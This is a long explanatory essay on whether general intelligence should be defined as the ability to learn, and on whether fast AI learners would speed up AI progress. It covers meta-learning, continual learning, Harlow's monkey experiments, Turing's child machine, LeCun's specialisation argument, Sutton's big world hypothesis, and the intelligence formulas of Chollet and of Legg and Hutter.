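# Learning to learn as a definition of general intelligence, and whether fast learners would accelerate AI progress

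## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind, unlike a program that can only play chess. The term has several rival definitions. Under one, a system is generally intelligent if it can quickly learn new knowledge and skills in almost any field, even if it starts out knowing little. Under another, general intelligence depends on the work the system can already do.

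The first view often comes with a forecast about AI systems that learn any job as fast as a person does and run as thousands of copies that combine what they learn. Some people expect such systems to speed up the economy sharply, or to speed up AI research, which would then produce still better learners. Others think regulation and the slowness of the physical world would limit the pace.

Both questions came up in November 2025, when the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever agreed without hesitation that the goal is a mind that "can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows how to do them all. Patel then asked whether deploying such a mind widely would set off an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. Sutskever was much less definite about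 this, saying that rapid economic growth seemed likely but that it was "hard to know" how rapid it would be.

That difference in confidence makes sense, because either claim can be true without the other. Even if general intelligence is the ability to learn, a system that learns bookkeeping as fast as any trainee might cost more to run than the trainee's salary, or the law might keep it out of the firms that want it. Conversely, someone who thinks AGI means doing the work can expect fast learners to transform the economy without calling them AGI when they are first switched on. Large economic effects might not even require fast learners. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in *Teaching AI to learn* from the AI news site Transformer, thinks models stuck at roughly their current level would still have a "transformational impact".

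The two claims also need different kinds of evidence, because a growth forecast can turn out wrong, while a definition can only be more or less useful. The choice of definition still matters in practice because it determines what people measure and when they announce that AGI has arrived.

### How a model is made and used

A present-day language model is a neural network, which consists of a huge number of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. After enough training, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, facts and know-how.

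Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces whole answers or carries out whole tasks, each result is scored, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

After that, the weights normally stay fixed. Transformer points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer from last month, the software around the model has saved notes in a database and added them to the model's input.

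The context window is the maximum size of that input, which includes the conversation so far, any documents, and the model's own earlier output. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, and by early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens. The model can't use information outside the window unless the software retrieves it into the window or it is already stored in the model's weights.

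One reason not to keep training a model while people use it is safety, since malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback. Another is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training changes the weights that carried old skills and makes those skills worse. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing old data in with the new, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. Researchers haven't settled how bad the problem is for the largest models. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues cite evidence in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that large pretrained models forget less, but Transformer mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more.

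### Four terms and a new bookkeeper

**In-context learning** is adapting to a task from what is in the current input, with no change to the weights. For example, if someone pastes a firm's bookkeeping rules and a dozen old invoices into a model's context window, the model can file a new invoice under the right account, as a new employee could by consulting the same documents. When the session ends, the model keeps nothing it learned.

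Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition, and some arguments about whether models "can learn" are really disagreements about what the word means. Transformer's article defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights, which excludes in-context learning. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) uses a textbook definition from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, under which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. By this definition, a model that files the thirteenth invoice better because it has seen the first twelve has learned something, even if only briefly.

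**Continual learning** is gaining and retaining knowledge and skill through use, without losing what was learned before. By the third month, for example, the employee knows that one supplier always bills freight twice and still remembers double-entry bookkeeping. Bell and colleagues split continual learning into two goals, quick adaptation and what they call memory consolidation. Consolidation includes storage, but the learner also has to build general knowledge that carries over to later tasks. The employee could save a note about the supplier, but a feel for which invoices look wrong is harder to write down.

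Now suppose this is the employee's fifth firm. At the first four, they learned where firms tend to differ and which questions to ask, so they settle in within a week instead of the two months they needed at the first. **Meta-learning**, or learning to learn, means getting faster at learning new tasks through experience of many others. Researchers picture it as two loops. Here, the inner loop is learning one firm's books, and the outer loop is getting better at that learning across firms.

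Binz and colleagues have a small example that shows what the outer loop produces. A biologist finds three insects of a new species, 16, 12 and 15 cm long, and wants to predict the length of the next. Assume that average lengths across all species follow a bell curve centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their own species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Before the first sighting the best guess is 10 cm. After three sightings, the best estimate weights each piece of information by one over its variance:

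(10/9 + 16/4 + 12/4 + 15/4) ÷ (1/9 + 3/4) ≈ 13.8 cm

The plain average of the three insects is 14.3 cm, and knowledge of other species lowers the estimate slightly. That knowledge is a prior, meaning what a learner knows about a task before starting it. A person wrote the prior into this calculation by hand, but in meta-learning a neural network learns it from experience. In the outer loop, researchers show the network one species after another, score it on the probability it gave to the next length, and adjust its weights to raise the score. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed while the network reads three lengths from a new species, and it gives nearly the same prediction as the exact calculation. OpenAI's researchers used the same terms for GPT-3, their 2020 language model, with pretraining as the outer loop and in-context learning as the inner one.

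The last of the four terms, **sample efficiency**, is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice. If our bookkeeper files 95 invoices in 100 correctly after seeing 30 examples, and another trainee needs 300 to reach the same accuracy, the bookkeeper has needed a tenth of the data. We can't tell why from the count alone. Maybe the bookkeeper learns quickly, or maybe most of the advantage comes from experience at the four earlier firms. Any definition of intelligence as learning has to address this ambiguity.

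### Harlow's monkeys

The psychologist Harry Harlow published the classic demonstration of learning to learn in 1949. A rhesus monkey saw two objects, one covering food and the other an empty well, and picked one. The experimenter then shuffled the left and right positions and offered the same two objects again, with the food still under the same one. After a set number of trials, the experimenter introduced a new pair.

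The first choice in each problem has to be a guess, but it reveals which object hides the food, so accuracy on the second trial shows how much a monkey learned from a single experience. According to Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the monkeys worked through 344 problems. On the first 8, they chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time, barely above chance. On the last 112, they averaged over 90%. *Structure learning in action* gives a higher figure of more than 95%, and *Going back to “basics”* (Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) puts the final success rate at almost 100%. These figures need not conflict with Medin's, which is an average over the last third of the experiment, when the monkeys may well have still been improving.

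Harlow concluded that the monkeys had gained "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem", and doubted that they would do much better than chance if they met the old problems again. He was too pessimistic about their memory. Medin reports that young monkeys in a 1956 study did better than chance on the first trial of 90 problems that the experimenters had accidentally repeated a month later. In a 1959 study, four monkeys with extensive training on 72 pairs still got about 90% right after gaps of one to seven months. So an animal can remember specific answers and also have a general ability to learn new problems of the same kind.

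Harlow claimed only limited generality for this skill, describing it as "learning how to learn efficiently in the situations the animal frequently encounters". Variety in training seems to help. In a 1968 experiment that Medin describes, monkeys given ten new problems each day did better on new objects afterward than monkeys whose ten daily problems included seven repeats.

*Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes how psychologists also tried and failed to rank species this way. In 1965 J. M. Warren published a chart on which a rhesus monkey reached 85% on second trials after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel reached only 60% after 1,800. By 1974 Warren had given up on the comparison, because the problems were visual and primates see better than most other mammals. When Bailey and Thomas later gave three rats problems with scented ping-pong balls, the rats averaged 87% on second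 trials by problems 16 to 30. Any ranking of animals or machines by learning speed faces the same difficulty, because the choice of problems can favor some learners over others.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) repeated Harlow's experiment with neural networks in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. They used reinforcement learning to train networks to choose between two photographs. In each series of trials with a pair, the same photograph earned the reward. They then froze the weights and tested the networks on new photographs. The successful networks guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from the second trial on. Because the weights were frozen, this learning had to happen in the networks' temporary internal activity, much as in-context learning does in a language model.

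However, only 43% of training runs reached that level, even with the better of two designs, and the team measured the networks at training episode 100,000, whereas Harlow's monkeys had 344 problems. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the monkeys could already see and had handled objects all their lives, but it shows that a network can be very sample-efficient in the inner loop after an extremely inefficient outer loop. Learning how to learn one family of problems also got in the way outside that family. In a simpler task in the same paper, networks chose between two slot machines. Some had trained on pairs with linked odds, where one machine was always good if the other was bad, and they learned new pairs of this kind quickly. On machines with unrelated odds, they did worse than networks that had trained on unrelated machines.

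### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

The dispute over AGI resembles an older distinction in psychology. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided human intelligence into fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skill such as vocabulary. Scores on tests of the two correlate, but fluid ability tends to decline from early adulthood, while crystallised ability holds up or keeps growing for decades. Cattell thought people use fluid intelligence to build crystallised intelligence. Those who define AGI by learning are asking for something like fluid intelligence, whereas a model fresh from pretraining has an enormous amount of something like crystallised intelligence. The match is loose, because a test of fluid intelligence gives someone a few minutes with a new puzzle, and learning a firm's books takes longer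 than that.

### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is older than Harlow. Thomas traces it to work on the "transfer of training" in the 1890s, and notes that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson described an experimental subject who "learns to learn" in 1942. The phrase entered machine learning with Schmidhuber (1987), a diploma thesis at Munich's technical university titled *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn*. Schmidhuber proposed that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving the strategies used to solve it. He acknowledged that the computers of the day were too weak to show much of this.

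In 1995 Sebastian Thrun found that object recognition programs generalised more accurately from less data if they had already encountered related tasks. This ties learning to learn directly to sample efficiency. Wang and colleagues follow the usage in Thrun and Pratt's book *Learning to Learn* (1998), in which a system meta-learns if it improves faster, on average, in each new task than it did in past ones. The subject became fashionable only in the 2010s, according to Schmidhuber's *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020).

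### Who holds what

Sutskever and Patel favour defining general intelligence by the ability to learn. So does the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning the skill gained relative to prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by performance, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

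On the forecast, Patel argues that copies of an AI that pool their learning would together be a superintelligence, even if AI never sped up AI research. Sutskever expects fast growth but won't say how fast. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the big economic changes to take decades.

People also disagree about how far off such learners are. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said there was some evidence that continual learning is easier than it seems. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks scaling up existing systems will be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought Google's much-praised attempt of late 2025 was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less".

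## The case that general intelligence is the ability to learn

Sutskever thinks that picturing AGI as a system that leaves training already able to do every job "overshot the target", since by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". People have a foundation of skills, but they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest. In the interview with Patel, he traced this picture of AGI to two sources. The term caught on mainly as a reaction to "narrow AI", such as a chess program that could beat Garry Kasparov and do nothing else, so people said that the field needed a general AI that could do everything. Pretraining then made the picture seem natural, because more of it made a model better at nearly everything at once.

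He would aim instead for a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who doesn't know much yet and is eager to become a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would do part of its learning after release, by trial and error on the job. This is a problem for any definition based on finished skills, because the system might fall short of the definition in its first week and meet it two years later with the same design.

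Sutskever never lays the argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. Whatever general intelligence is, people have it.
2. No person knows how to do more than a few jobs.
3. So general intelligence can't consist in already knowing how to do most jobs.
4. What people do have is the ability to learn almost any job.
5. So general intelligence is the ability to learn.

The history of the words gives little reason to prefer one definition of AGI over the other. A chess program can't play draughts or learn to play it, so calling it narrow is consistent with both definitions.

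Someone who defines AGI by performance can accept that each person knows only a few jobs and still keep the definition. OpenAI's charter sets a standard that no individual could meet, but this is a problem only if the aim was to describe the intelligence an individual has. A definition could also set a lower standard and still ignore learning. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, whom Johnson quotes in a UC San Diego article, agrees that nobody knows everything and concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

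The last step is the weakest, because people have many things besides the ability to learn. A thought experiment helps support it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement learning researcher Khurram Javed asks whether people a thousand years ago were as intelligent as people are now, and whether one of them could learn today's skills after exposure to today's culture. Most of us would probably say yes to both. If so, human intelligence stayed about the same while the number of things people can do grew enormously, as we would expect if intelligence is the ability to learn. Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, instead emphasizes that people can build rockets because they have inherited 10,000 years of knowledge, which school passes on much faster than experience would.

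### Two students and a teenage driver

Sutskever supports the last step with a story about two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models are an even more extreme version of the first student, because companies collect every contest problem they can find and generate more. If he's right, a contest score is a poor guide to how well a model will handle unfamiliar work.

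When Patel asked what the quicker student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied only that some people have "it". But years of reading, arguing and solving puzzles could be a large part of "it".

Sutskever takes seriously the old question of whether people learn from little data because evolution prepared them or because they are better learners. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but our ancestors needed good eyesight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have supplied most of the ability. Sutskever reckons that at the age of five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, yet people learn them reliably from little data. He takes this as a sign that people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

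I wouldn't put too much weight on this inference. Programming is new, but planning, following rules and using language are not, and a 15-year-old who takes up programming has already had about ten years of school.

Sutskever treats people as proof that someone can build a better learner, but he admits that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make building one harder. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the secrecy may hide a lack of special ideas. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified three days after the interview that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be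 missing. These doubts are about whether anyone can build such a learner soon, and the definition could be good even if nobody can.

### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing proposed something close to the 15-year-old in 1950, when he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He wanted a computer that could hold a typed conversation well enough for a questioner to mistake it for a person, and he thought this method would be quicker than writing the whole program by hand. He guessed that the computer would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so about sixty people working at his rate would need fifty years to fill that storage, even if they never threw anything away.

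Turing hoped that a child's mind was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank pages, so that something like it would be easy to program. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed, so programmers would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then build another and compare. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter doing the selecting. It is also the two-loop picture of meta-learning, with the experimenter running the outer loop, 37 years before Schmidhuber's thesis.

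Turing also saw a problem with teaching by reward and punishment alone. Roughly speaking, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted the teacher to be able to give instructions in some language as well. Sutskever similarly complains that in present-day reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution before it gets a score, and it learns relatively little from each attempt. Patel contrasts this with junior researchers, who pick up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation and from the mentor's code.

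Pretraining follows much of Turing's plan, since it starts with random weights and a fairly simple learning procedure and leaves the rest to education. But Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. Sutskever points out that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining, yet avoids mistakes that the models make. The other big difference is that developers normally freeze the weights after training.

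Turing only partly supports the learning definition, though. He proposed learning as a way to build the machine, but he would have judged the result by its conversation. A program written entirely by hand by sixty people over fifty years could have passed his test even if it never learned anything afterwards.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Sutskever's argument assumes that people are generally intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) denies this. Its four authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was for many years a leading AI researcher at Meta. They argue that evolution specialised people for surviving in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, while for computers it's the other way round. Many people regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess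 player ever, yet a program that beats him isn't particularly difficult to write. Most people also can't navigate by echolocation the way bats can. LeCun and his co-authors think people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

LeCun and Sutskever would both say that a human is not an AGI, but for different reasons. Sutskever's is that people lack knowledge that they could gain by studying. LeCun and his co-authors think people could never become good at some tasks, however much they studied.

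Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 that Yann LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the exchange. Hassabis said a brain is roughly a general-purpose computer, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that it was amazing that people had invented chess in the first place, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

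Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have finite time, memory and attention, and under those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. I think they're right. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable if you gave it unlimited time and memory, so generality in that sense is too easy to achieve to be worth much.

The point about inventing chess is harder to answer. If people could learn only the kinds of things that evolution prepared them for, it would be strange that they can design aircraft. Carlsen's losses show a limit on how well a person can play chess, but not on how many different skills a person can learn. Sutskever's remarks about mathematics and programming also count against the paper on this point.

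The paper proposes to replace AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. To make room for it, the authors sort existing definitions by whether the system has to do tasks straight away or only learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks it has to cover. They then find a fault with each one:

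- Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible with finite resources.
- Definitions that cover only human tasks, or only valuable ones, are inconsistent, because they call something general that isn't.
- OpenAI's definition is impossible to assess, because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks.

Learning, they say, comes with an obvious measure, which is how fast the system acquires new skills.

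I don't think the measure is that obvious. The paper's introduction mentions both the time needed to learn a task and the range of tasks a system can learn, but the formal metric is speed alone, so it can't be used to compare a system that can learn each of ten tasks in a day with one that can learn each of a thousand tasks in a week. It's also unclear whether speed means time or amount of practice. A program that plays ten million practice games against itself in an afternoon is fast by the clock but extremely slow if you count games. The metric also doesn't require the system to remember one skill while it learns the next. And testers still have to choose the tasks, which brings back the problem with Warren's chart of monkeys and rats. The authors openly leave it to others to define which tasks are useful. Chollet's formula, which they consider the closest to their own definition, at least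 accounts for prior knowledge and experience.

The paper also uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem to argue against systems that are supposed to do everything. Roughly, the theorem is that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can only do better by suiting the particular problems it meets. But the theorem is about methods of learning and searching, so it counts equally against a system that is supposed to *learn* everything. SAI avoids this objection because it only has to learn useful tasks, and a definition based on performance could avoid it by covering only useful tasks too.

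Goldfeder and colleagues' main practical disagreement with Sutskever is over specialisation. In the interview, he envisioned one model whose copies learn every job. They want many specialists, because training a network on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. Their example is AlphaFold, which got so good at predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt a system that also had to fold laundry would do as well. They also think comparing AI with people is a distraction in the long run.

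This gap is smaller than it looks, since 15-year-olds specialise too, and copies of one design could each become expert in a different field. It becomes a real disagreement if someone wants to merge those experts back into a single model.

### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, recently founded a company called Oak Lab with Javed, a former student. Their case for learning depends on the size of the world and very little on what people are like. *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Alberta AI institute Amii, summarises an early version by Javed. It says that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent (the system that perceives and acts in it), so the agent couldn't represent the best way to behave even with infinite data.

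Sutton gave the reasoning in the Sequoia Capital podcast. The world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds can't each hold a complete model of the other, so every agent has to rely on rough approximations. An approximation is most useful when it is fitted to the part of the world the agent is in, even though this makes it less accurate for all the other parts. When the agent meets a different part, it has to adjust the approximation, so there is never a good time to stop learning. Sutton finds it odd that the field needs the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual.

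Sonya Huang, the other host, asked why developers couldn't generate synthetic data from endless simulated worlds and prepare the model for everything in advance. Sutton answered that any program for generating the data would describe a small world. It wouldn't include the wear in one particular robot's motors, or what the person across the table is thinking. Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To train it on synthetic data, you'd first have to find experts who could work out the right data, but the drone could learn from its own flights.

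Huang then brought up self-driving cars, which several companies had trained mostly in simulation with good results. Javed replied that large teams of engineers must have kept correcting the simulations whenever they failed to match the road. On that account, it was the engineers who were learning from experience. This is a good reply, although it means accepting that simulation works when a problem is valuable enough to justify paying the engineers.

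The world is almost certainly bigger than any agent. The implications for a particular job depend on how much of the world the job involves. Chess is a small world, and a program with frozen weights can keep beating Carlsen indefinitely. Bookkeeping is a mixture, because double entry has been the same for centuries while suppliers and tax rules keep changing. Javed's original hypothesis was only about "many problems", and finding out how many would take evidence about actual jobs.

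Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, worked out a mathematical version. They treat the agent as a pattern inside its environment, as a pattern of black and white cells can exist on the infinite grid of Conway's Game of Life. Because the agent is finite and its environment is infinite, the agent is always short of capacity, however large it gets. They show that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning.

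However, this result depends on how the experiments score agents. An agent's score is how much it reduces its prediction errors by continuing to learn, compared with an agent that has stopped, so an agent that stops learning gains nothing by definition. The paper makes the hypothesis precise, but it doesn't show whether ordinary work rewards continued learning in the same way. Such agents may also be hard to build. Deep nonlinear networks, the broad family that includes language models, struggled to keep adapting on the paper's artificial test problem, while simpler linear networks got better at this as they got larger.

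### Knowing a lot or learning fast

Suppose one AI system starts out knowing every country's accounting rules but needs ten thousand corrected examples to learn a new firm's habits. Another starts out knowing about as much as a bright school-leaver but can master any firm's books within a month.

Sutskever would choose the apprentice. He allows for a foundation of skills, and a 15-year-old knows far more than a newborn, so the apprentice presumably has to know something at the start, though Sutskever doesn't say how much. Turing's questioner, who sees only typed answers, would probably prefer the veteran at first, but might not be able to tell the two apart once the apprentice had finished its education.

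The apprentice is ahead by Goldfeder and colleagues' standard because it learns faster, and the veteran's knowledge helps only if it shortens the time needed for the next task. But the apprentice isn't an SAI unless it can eventually surpass good human bookkeepers, and surpass people in other fields too.

The big world hypothesis instead favours learning that continues, whether or not it is fast. Javed's example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their body is. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. That is slow, but it's the kind of adaptability Javed wants in a machine. On this view, a veteran that keeps learning slowly for years could be better than an apprentice whose developers freeze its weights after the first month. If the developers freeze the veteran instead, its knowledge goes out of date as fast as the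 job changes.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", and he expects people to copy experienced robots and let the copies keep learning. If copying is easy, only the first apprentice in each trade has to start with little knowledge. Later copies would begin with everything it had learned, and would soon know as much as the veteran while still learning faster.

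## Chollet's formula for learning efficiency

If the veteran bookkeeper and the apprentice both end up filing 95 of 100 invoices correctly, their scores don't show which of them learns better. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offered a way to tell them apart by defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet, then at Google, wrote the definition as a formula and published a set of puzzles meant to test it.

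### Buying skill

Chollet starts from the premise that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task they know about in advance. One way is to build knowledge of the task into the system. IBM's engineers designed Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, for chess, and the machine and the lessons of building it carried over only to similar board games.

The other way is to add training data. OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found strategies that reliably beat it.

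In the extreme case, a program could store situations with good responses to them, then respond to each new situation by repeating the response stored for the most similar one. With enough examples, the program would master any video game, but its ability to generalise would never improve.

Chollet thinks people are right to treat skill at chess as a sign of intelligence in other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine can play well without such an ability. Chollet gives the same answer to the complaint that sceptics change the standard for intelligence whenever a program does something clever. On his account, the intelligence behind Deep Blue was in its engineers.

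The argument works best where data is practically unlimited, as in games. Chollet mentions evidence that 30 million training situations weren't enough to teach a neural network to drive by plain imitation. Where enough data is that hard to get, a high score is better evidence of how well the system learns. Chollet also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if people only want the system to do the specified task. For example, a firm that only needs its invoices filed has no reason to care how the system learned.

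### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from what it produces. The learner, or "intelligent system", trains on a task and then outputs a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for that task. Only the skill program is tested. With neural networks, the learner would be the training procedure plus the starting network, and the skill program would be the trained network.

The formula gives the intelligence of a system IS over a scope of tasks:

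I(IS, scope) = Avg over T in scope [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD(IS,T,C) ÷ (P(IS,T) + E(IS,T,C)) ]

- T is a task. The scope contains the tasks that someone considers worth doing and that the system is able to learn.
- ω_T is the value of the task, which the person making the comparison has to choose. θ_T is the level of skill that counts as good enough.
- C is a curriculum, meaning the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training. P_C is the probability of that curriculum. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a system that gets there half the time receives half the credit.
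- GD is generalisation difficulty, or how much the test demands beyond what training called for.
- P(IS,T) is the system's prior, the relevant knowledge it had at the start.
- E is experience, the relevant new information it received during training.

Roughly, each task contributes skill times difficulty, divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. A second version of the formula uses the highest skill the system can reach instead of a fixed threshold.

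The formula takes an average, so a system doesn't score higher just because it can learn more kinds of task. Goldfeder and colleagues' speed metric has the same limitation. Chollet addresses it in his formula by allowing comparisons only between systems that can learn the same tasks, and only at a skill level they can all reach.

### Measuring knowledge by program length

Difficulty, priors and experience are different kinds of thing, so Chollet measures them in a common unit taken from algorithmic information theory. This theory measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros contain very little information because a short loop prints them all, while a trillion random digits almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the digits themselves. The theory also measures the information in one string relative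 to another, by the length of the shortest program that prints the first when given the second as input. For example, a program that is given last year's tax code may need to contain only a short list of amendments to print this year's.

Suppose the shortest program that files one firm's invoices well enough is 1,000 bits long. If it takes 400 more bits to produce that program from what the veteran knows on the first morning, the veteran started with 600 bits of relevant knowledge, so the prior is 0.6. Knowing French cooking would hardly affect this number, because only information about the task counts.

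The formula measures experience similarly, one training step at a time. Experience at each step is how much the new data could shorten the program the learner is still missing, if the learner used the data perfectly. Repeating lessons a learner has already absorbed adds nothing to its experience. If two learners get the same 100 steps of lessons, and one absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps while the other needs all 100, only the first 10 count for the fast learner, but all 100 count for the slow one.

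Generalisation difficulty compares two programs, the shortest one that does perfectly in training and the shortest one that is good enough on the test. It is the fraction of the test program that is still missing when the training program and the initial system are already available. (Chollet's text calls it the fraction "explained", but the formula gives the unexplained part, and so do the examples.)

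In one of these examples, the training data are two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". The test point is −0.1, whose correct label is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that the simplest account of the past can be a poor preparation for the future, and compares this to a ten-year-old who has learned only how to get the most candy.

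### Equal skill, unequal intelligence

Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. The veteran and the apprentice both reach the required skill, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for each. The veteran has a prior of 0.6 and the apprentice has 0.1. Both gain 0.2 of experience. Leaving out the value and skill terms, which are the same for both:

Veteran: 0.4 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5

Apprentice: 0.4 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) ≈ 1.33

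Their skill is equal, but by this measure the apprentice is more than two and a half times as intelligent.

Prior knowledge lowers the result in two ways. It adds to the bottom of the fraction, and it limits the top, because whatever the system already knows can't be part of what is missing. Difficulty can therefore never exceed 1 minus the prior. An expert with a prior of 0.9 and experience of 0.1 would get at most 0.1, and a system that could already do the whole job would get zero. Chollet intends this, since such a system has nothing to learn. But because a low result may belong to either a slow learner or an expert, it isn't useful for deciding whom to hire.

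The formula also doesn't specify when to start counting a learner's experience. If the learner is a network with random weights, pretraining is part of its experience, and the total is enormous. If the learner is the pretrained model, everything it absorbed in pretraining is prior knowledge, and only the part relevant to the new task counts. Wang and colleagues' networks would be inefficient learners by the first count and efficient ones by the second.

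A similar problem arises with learning to learn. Chollet says that a learner's knowledge about the world should count against it, but its strategies for acquiring knowledge shouldn't, because they "are intelligence". He concedes in a footnote that the boundary is subjective, and his formula doesn't separate the two, since it measures the prior using the whole initial system, including the learning procedure. For example, a bookkeeper who has worked at four firms has a sense of which questions to ask at the fifth, and it's hard to say whether that is a learning strategy or knowledge about the world.

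### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used shortest programs to define intelligence, but they scored performance. For them, intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, puzzle or job in which the agent acts and receives observations and rewards. Their formula is:

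Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π,μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, which is at most 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

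They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

Deep Blue also scores badly on this measure, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and the machine is useless in the others. Even a crude program that keeps a table of which action led to reward after each observation would score higher.

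The two definitions treat stored knowledge differently. Legg and Hutter say they "simply do not care" if an agent gets its results from an impossibly large table of precomputed answers, as long as it succeeds in a huge range of environments. For Chollet, that agent's skill would come entirely from stored answers rather than efficient learning. Learning still helps under Legg and Hutter's measure, because an agent that works out sooner what kind of environment it is in collects more reward. In practice, their definition measures performance over so many tasks that only a learner could do well.

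### Programs that nobody can find

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program for a string. If one existed, someone could use it to write a program under a million bits long that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is over a million bits long. This is a contradiction, because the program that printed the string is itself under a million bits long.

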